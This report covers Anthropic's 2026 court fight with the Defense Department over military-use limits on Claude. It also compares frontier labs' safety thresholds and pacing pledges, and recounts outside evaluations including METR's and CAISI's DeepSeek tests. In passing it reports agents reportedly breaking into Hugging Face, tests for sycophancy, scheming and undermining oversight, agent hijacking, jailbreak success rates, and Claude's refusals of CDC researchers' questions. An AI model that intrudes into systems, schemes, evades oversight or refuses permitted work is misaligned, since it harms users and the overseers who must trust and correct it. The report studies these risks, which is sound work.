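Anthropic's first clash with the US government in 2026, before the export-control order of June, was over military use of its Claude models. It began as a contract negotiation with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In February the company refused to drop two limits on military use, and the department declared it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with saboteurs and foreign spies in mind. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other, and the litigation was still open in late November.

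### The contract and the two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin reviewed the emails and memos the government filed. She ruled mostly for Anthropic, and her tone reflects that, but most of the facts were undisputed.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and its counterintelligence agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this time, Anthropic's usage policy, which lists uses that customers agree to avoid, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon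 allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". On 9 January Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. From December until early March, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

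Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Invoking the Act would mean treating Claude as essential, which is hard to reconcile with a designation that treats it as too dangerous to buy.

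Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work, and government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for that. The formal designation followed on 3 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

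### What each side thought the risk was

Anthropic assessed the risks of particular uses. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful programme could still endanger Americans' rights. He also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, so reliability was a concern behind both limits.

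Michael set out the department's assessment of Anthropic as a supplier in a four-page memo on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. He argued that a company that insists on permitting less than the law allows gives itself an "operational veto", because it might disable the model or change how it behaves during an operation if it believed someone had crossed its limits. He added that the risk had grown as Anthropic aired the dispute in the press.

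The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a more measured version of this case after Lin's ruling. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a mission-critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. This concern is reasonable, because a commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work, whatever its maker thinks of the mission.

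Evidence settled some of the factual questions in the dispute. Anthropic's staff testified that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and cannot see what users ask it. Changing the model requires replacing it with a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test first. The government offered no evidence against this and stopped relying on its claim to the contrary. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. This is a prediction about the company's motives, and testing each version can reduce the worry but not remove it.

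Whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons was also a question of fact that a joint assessment could have addressed. The department already tested each model on prompts that imitated real tasks, but the district court's ruling mentions no joint test on this point. At the February meeting, Hegseth contested Anthropic's right to write its view of Claude's limits into a contract, but he does not seem to have contested the view itself. Amodei agreed that the department, "not private companies", makes military decisions, but he would not supply Claude for these two uses.

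The disagreement over who may set limits on military use also affected how the two sides described the facts. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations, while Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions. The call is a concession if Anthropic is entitled to set limits, but it is the veto the department complained about if the department is entitled to every lawful use.

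The limits were weaker than either side's language suggested. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not directly see how the department used Claude. If officials broke the terms and Anthropic found out, it could at most have complained of a breach of contract. The limits therefore gave Anthropic no way to halt an operation and gave Americans little protection from surveillance.

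### Two laws, two courts

The department had designated Anthropic under two separate laws. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and they came out differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may do so |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in Washington |
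| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Judgment | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In her March injunction, Lin (2026) restored the situation as it was on 27 February, before the announcements. She left the department free to stop using Claude and switch suppliers, so the case was not about whether the military had to buy from Anthropic. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the parties agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

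The Washington judges were less receptive from the start. They refused to suspend the second designation, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

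In August Lin decided the San Francisco case on three main grounds. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. It had denied the company notice and a chance to reply before acting. And the law it used was aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The department also broke its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Nothing in the record explained why milder measures would not have been enough.

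The most awkward evidence for the government was an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation. He wrote that he thought the two sides were "very close here" on a contract, though two days earlier he had called the company an unacceptable national security threat.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the department in September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a law firm's summary, reports that the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model after deployment. The judges accepted that the department had no adequate milder option and treated its failure to give advance notice as a harmless error. They also found that the department made the designation because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the decision was unconnected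 to the company's public advocacy.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible operation would break its terms. Lin had considered what appear to be the same episodes and given them little weight. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the refusals. In the second, an Anthropic executive had questioned an operation in a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

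The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split. The Washington majority did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice, but held that the second law doesn't require malice. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought it did. But the wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. From the same events, Lin found that the government had acted because of Anthropic's speech, while the majority found that it had acted because of the contract refusal.

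The strongest part of the September ruling is its argument about training, because a model can refuse a task that nobody thought to test. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the argument isn't specific to Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the ruling could let the government use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs.

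On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

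Neither side had softened by then. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described go beyond the two limits the company had refused to drop in the negotiations.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The court papers describe its terms only through a memo that Amodei reportedly sent to his staff and that The Information, a technology news site, published. In the memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He had an interest in criticizing the deal, since his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the department's business.

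Hegseth's January memorandum required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted it. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic differed mostly in how they tried to limit military use. Anthropic wanted a contractual promise that it had no technical means of enforcing, while OpenAI would have given the department broad contractual rights and relied on technical measures to prevent misuse.

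The phrase "any lawful use" lets the department decide how to use the technology, within the law. It does not address Amodei's main objection on surveillance, which was that the law is inadequate. A company can sign a contract with this phrase while privately believing that mass surveillance is wrong, just as people with different views can all endorse freedom of speech in Sunstein's example. The agreement holds until the department wants to do something lawful that OpenAI finds unacceptable. If the safety layer then blocked a lawful operation, it would fit the D.C. Circuit's idea of a supply-chain risk better than an unenforceable clause does.

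### Why this dispute went to court

The same company and government settled their June dispute over a Fable 5 jailbreak in eighteen days. The difference is probably that a jailbreak can be tested and patched, while no test can show who should decide how the military uses a model. A new filter let each side act in June without giving up its view of the risk, which is harder to do with a contract clause that one side calls a veto.

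This explanation is incomplete, because Michael thought a contract was very close even after the designation, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A disagreement about authority could therefore have ended in a signed compromise or a cancelled contract without going to court. Anthropic sued over the penalty, which it could apparently have escaped only by abandoning limits it considered essential to its founding purpose, and Hegseth had called his decision final. The June order was also severe, but it could be resolved through engineering work.

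The two cases are hard to distinguish by how much was at stake. Anthropic estimated that the designation could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and the June order took the company's newest models off the market. The government invoked national security in both cases.

The people and agencies involved explain more. The Commerce Department, which handled the June order, could rely on CAISI to test the safeguards. At the Pentagon, the chief negotiator also wrote the risk assessment, after the president and the secretary had publicly insulted the company. But the same officials reached a deal with OpenAI that same day, so their temperament can't fully explain the dispute. The government as a whole also did not refuse to work with Anthropic. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, Amodei had friendly talks at the White House about Anthropic's Mythos model. According to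 news reports at the time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was already deploying it. Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May.

So the subject of the dispute seems to have mattered more than the people. Both sides wanted to use Mythos to find software flaws, and neither had to concede anything about autonomous weapons to do so. The timing may also have helped, because by June officials knew from Lin's injunction that a court would examine their reasons, which could have made them more eager to settle. Nobody involved has said so, and two disputes are too few to separate that effect from the others.

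## AI developers' differing safety thresholds

AI companies disagree with one another and with governments about when a model becomes dangerous enough to need special measures. The largest developers each publish a safety framework, which lists the risks the company tracks and what it will do when a model reaches a certain level of capability. When OpenAI and Anthropic each released a leading model in September 2026, the rules they used to judge the models listed different sets of dangers.

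### Three frameworks side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has had nine editions since 2023, and the latest took effect on 8 July. The table paraphrases the equivalent documents from OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework, April 2025 edition) and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 edition). OpenAI's wording may change, because Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

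| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misaligned AI |
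| Biological thresholds | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make a known kind of weapon. Higher: replaces the scarce specialists needed for a new kind | High: gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
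| Cyber thresholds | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| AI-research thresholds | Could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Progress well above the 2020–2024 rate, for example double; or full automation of any Google team that improves AI |
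| What crossing triggers | Filters, access controls, security and published risk reports, but no unconditional promise to stop | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: sufficient safeguards during development too | Tighter security and a reviewed argument that the model is safe, before release and, for AI research, before large-scale internal use |

The biological thresholds are the most similar, since OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's lower threshold both concern a person with basic training and a known kind of weapon. But OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, while the baseline for Anthropic's higher threshold is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, which depends on how many attackers there are and what they already have, so a test score alone is not enough to tell whether a model has reached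 it.

### Astra and Opus 5.5

On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later it began to release Astra to selected customers. According to Axios, only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities. The Critical label required OpenAI to have safeguards that the company itself judged sufficient, but did not require it to hold the model back.

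Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month and assessed it under its own categories, which include no cyber threshold. The two announcements therefore don't show that only OpenAI had built a dangerous hacking tool. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, a powerful hacking model, to a small group of partners even though its policy has no cyber level for the model to reach. The two companies acted alike, but only OpenAI had published a threshold that called for it, so outsiders have less information for predicting what Anthropic would do with its next model.

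The AI-research thresholds all contain numbers, but they are harder to compare than they look. A laboratory whose pace of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold and match Google DeepMind's example, but would fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. The companies also measure speed from different starting points. Anthropic requires double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress, an 81-fold gain, in one year.

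Anthropic stresses that doubling progress differs from doubling its researchers' productivity, since doubling inputs need not double progress. In July it also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace flat. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the Opus 5.5 system card (the safety document published with the model) gives an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

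So an outsider can learn little from the labels themselves. They can learn more by comparing scores on the same test, with the safeguards in the same state, or by comparing what the companies did, such as who they allowed to use a model.

### The unilateralist's curse

Differences in safety thresholds matter more because a cautious firm cannot protect the public from a careless one. The public can be at risk even when no firm is careless.

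In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody, and each member judges separately whether it is a good idea. If the action is harmful, the member who takes it will tend to be the one who most overestimated its value. The group therefore acts too often, even though every member means well. Something similar happens in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overvalued the item.

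Suppose that n firms each have a model that is unsafe to release, and each has probability p of wrongly judging it safe. A single firm gets it right with probability 1 − p. If the firms' mistakes are independent, they all get it right with probability (1 − p)^n, and the probability that at least one of them releases is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If five firms each independently have a 10% chance of misjudging an unsafe model as safe and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten firms, it is 65%. For five firms together to pose the same 10% risk as a single firm, each would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

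The assumption that firms err independently is doubtful, because AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar tests, so the same flaw can mislead several of them. Suppose each of five firms still errs 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from a flaw that misleads all five at once. The chance that at least one mistakenly releases a model falls to about 28%, but the chance that all five do rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20. Competition also links firms' decisions, because once one firm has released a model, the next may feel freer to follow, especially if it takes the latest model as its baseline.

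A shared test can make things worse if the test is bad and everybody relies on it. Sharing results helps much more. If five independent teams examined the same model and released it only when at least three judged it safe, an unsafe model would get through less than 1% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend roughly this when they suggest that members of a group pool their reasoning or defer to the group's judgement. The best arrangement for AI is probably separate tests with pooled results, since independent errors make a majority reliable.

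Deferring to the group also has drawbacks, because the lone dissenter is sometimes right. A rule that let any firm veto a release would create the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since one overcautious firm could keep a safe model from everyone. The formula applies fully when a single release is enough to do the damage, as with open-weight models that nobody can recall, and less well when a company can switch its model off.

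### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to preserve themselves or undermine oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts and scheming.

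Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily with simulated misuse, including requests about bioweapons. Most of the models showed some sycophancy. OpenAI found that the Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to test for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more of those questions and got more of them wrong.

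That last result partly reflects different values, because the companies had struck different balances between refusing unhelpfully and giving a confident wrong answer. The rest is useful evidence, though each company knew its own models better than the other's and neither treated the results as an exact comparison. The exercise did not test either company's thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks. Because it covered models already on sale, it could help a company find blind spots but could not have stopped an unsafe release.

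Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have repeated the exchange. Commercial rivalry was already straining it in 2025, when Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for violating Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, an automated auditing tool that any developer can run, and used it on 14 models from several companies. Petri gives companies a shared test that they can use without cooperating. In June 2026 Amazon's report on Fable 5 again showed that outsiders can find problems a developer's own testers missed. The jailbreak scales that followed are the closest the industry has come to a common measure.

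### If a rival releases first

All three companies have written down what they might do if a competitor is less careful. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind says in less specific terms that its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

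A clause in Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) credits Anthropic with publicly stating a clear condition, but points out that the clause relaxes a commitment without reducing harm.

As of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite on 24 February that dropped the pledge to pause if adequate safeguards were missing. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

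Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer should make a strong case that no user, even one backed by a leading state, could cause a catastrophe with its models. It thinks the developer should also be able to show the same for its own staff, including the chief executive.

Anthropic defends the change on collective action grounds, arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. The five-firm example gives this some support, since a firm that never makes a mistake lowers the chance of an unsafe release only from 41% to 34%. But the example also counts against the relaxation clauses, because a firm that lets its error rate rise to 20% raises that chance to about 48%. The argument that another firm would release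 an unsafe model anyway justifies relaxing safeguards only if the first unsafe release does nearly all the harm.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, those that cross its automated-research threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, but Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Both conditions will be hard to meet while laboratories keep their best models secret. The most likely situation seems to be a close race in which some rivals are careless, and in that case Anthropic promises only to strongly consider a pause.

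Anthropic's new policy makes it harder to use marginal risk as an excuse in private. The company says it will acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if it thinks they add little to the risk from other developers. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers, must both approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer decide.

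The critic Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of Anthropic decisions he held against the company, because it gives up the commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot show that the risk is under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports the list and Amodei's reply, in which he pointed to costly decisions such as delaying Mythos, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing the Pentagon's terms. Those decisions are evidence about the company's character, but rivals and governments can plan around a published commitment before they know how a decision will turn out.

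### Planning for failure

Mengesha's paper identifies a gap in planning for failed safeguards, which better thresholds would not fix. He examined how the developers' frameworks fit into the wider system of labs, regulators and operators of critical infrastructure, and found that nearly all the effort goes into prevention. The frameworks set out what makes a company raise its own safeguards, but they include little about how companies and governments would respond together if a safeguard failed, particularly when one failure leads to another, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory.

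He attributes this to incentives. Everyone benefits from better preparation, but the firm that slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the cost alone. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, which helps them bargain with regulators and rivals. He cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to pay jointly to avoid a disaster. When they did not know exactly where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI developers seem to be in a similar position, since they cannot agree where their own danger points are.

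He proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. For each one, AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and companies that failed to act on their own triggers could lose a bond.

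The registry would be especially useful for the clauses about careless rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had to file the exact release that would make it relax its safeguards, each could see whether the other was waiting for it to go first. Mengesha admits that companies might file plans they did not intend to follow, or might influence the choice of scenarios. Nobody has tried the idea, so the case for it rests on comparisons with nuclear safety and public health. Mengesha also credits the frameworks with firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, which is no longer accurate for Anthropic's.

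### Pledges to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. First, companies would embed outside experts as evaluators, with access like an employee's. Second, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI development. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei's call and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

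The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as supporters of the call to slow down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Yet on 29 September Trump and six companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

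As reported, the accord deals with how companies check themselves and sets aside the question of how fast they should develop AI, so opponents of a slowdown could sign it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord advocated steps similar to his own. That is a generous reading, because an auditor who inspects a company's controls may learn much less than an evaluator who works inside the company.

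Amodei expects good practice to spread through competition, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in them. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's race to the top comes with a race to build more powerful AI, and that even the top it is aiming for would be woefully inadequate. His objection is hard to dismiss, though it would apply less to embedded evaluators than to most safety practices, because the evaluators could report on the race itself.

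### What outside evaluators have seen

Most of the published results since September concern Anthropic. The non-profit evaluator METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and published its findings on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review explains that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but made no cuts. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its terms for embedded evaluators, and expected better access in future.

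METR's second, much deeper project examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over 11 weeks, its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were even roughly right, large productivity gains can produce much smaller gains in the pace of progress.

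METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said the project was separate from the pledge about embedded evaluators and had begun well before it. METR reached its conclusions independently, but everybody else has to take them partly on trust.

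### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether the company had crossed its own threshold. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article credited partly to a bot, reports that METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers on both sides still leaned towards "not crossed".

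The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so the evidence could not show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. The threshold at least gave both parties a single question to argue about, with a stated baseline.

Anthropic changed its answer soon afterwards, in the documents for its stock-market listing. On 2 November it told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it. In the later filing, which Zinner quotes, the company bases this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Its policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because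 one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall and expected progress.

They leave it unclear which of Anthropic's models, if any, is now "highly capable", the term on which its promises to delay depend. The policy also requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers such a model. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website, and the filing gives no forecast figures for an outsider to check. The fullest public statement about a safety threshold came from a company's duty to warn its shareholders.

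Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to several projects, none of which requires it to stop development. They include ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development, and systematic checks on how its models tend to behave. Another is an internal method for finding jailbreaks that outperforms the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it completed this project on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with its reward programmes for breaking its biological-weapons filters.

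### Slowing down alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, or about one every month or two. At that pace, a wait of 60 to 90 days would often have lasted until the next model was ready, while 14 days would have covered only a fraction of the time between models.

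Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

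No outside body has publicly confirmed these company announcements. The delay probably has a commercial cost, since Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are only a few months apart. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not promised to wait with Anthropic, so they could catch up during the delay.

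## National testing of the same models, apart and together

Governments often test the same AI model separately, and since 2024 some national AI institutes have also tested models together. Separate and joint testing are both best documented for Chinese open-weight models, because institutes can download and test them without the developer's permission.

### DeepSeek in 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, following an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to study leading Chinese models. CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standardised tests, including some private ones it had built itself.

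The American models led on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses planted instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the planted instructions 12 times as often as those built on the American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

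Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The jailbreak figures are a good reason for a company to hesitate before building a product on R1-0528. They are weak evidence about foreign AI in general, because all three models came from one company.

Privacy regulators had acted against DeepSeek eight months earlier over its chatbot service's handling of users' data. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company told it that DeepSeek did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In mid-February South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads of the app. DeepSeek admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law, and the regulator later found that the company had sent users'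 data abroad without their consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April.

China's foreign ministry said in February that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally. It accused other countries of stretching the idea of national security to cover trade and technology.

Italy and South Korea had similar privacy complaints, and the outcomes differed largely because DeepSeek accepted South Korea's authority and denied Italy's. CAISI's findings concern a separate risk. A firm that runs R1 on its own computers sends DeepSeek no data, so the privacy complaints would not apply to it, but its copy would be just as easy to jailbreak.

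### How far behind was DeepSeek V4 Pro?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and its technical report presented the model as roughly level with the best American ones. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. The UK's AISI tested it on cyber tasks alone and published the results in July, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Tester | What it tested | Models that V4 Pro resembled | Gap |
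|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its data | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
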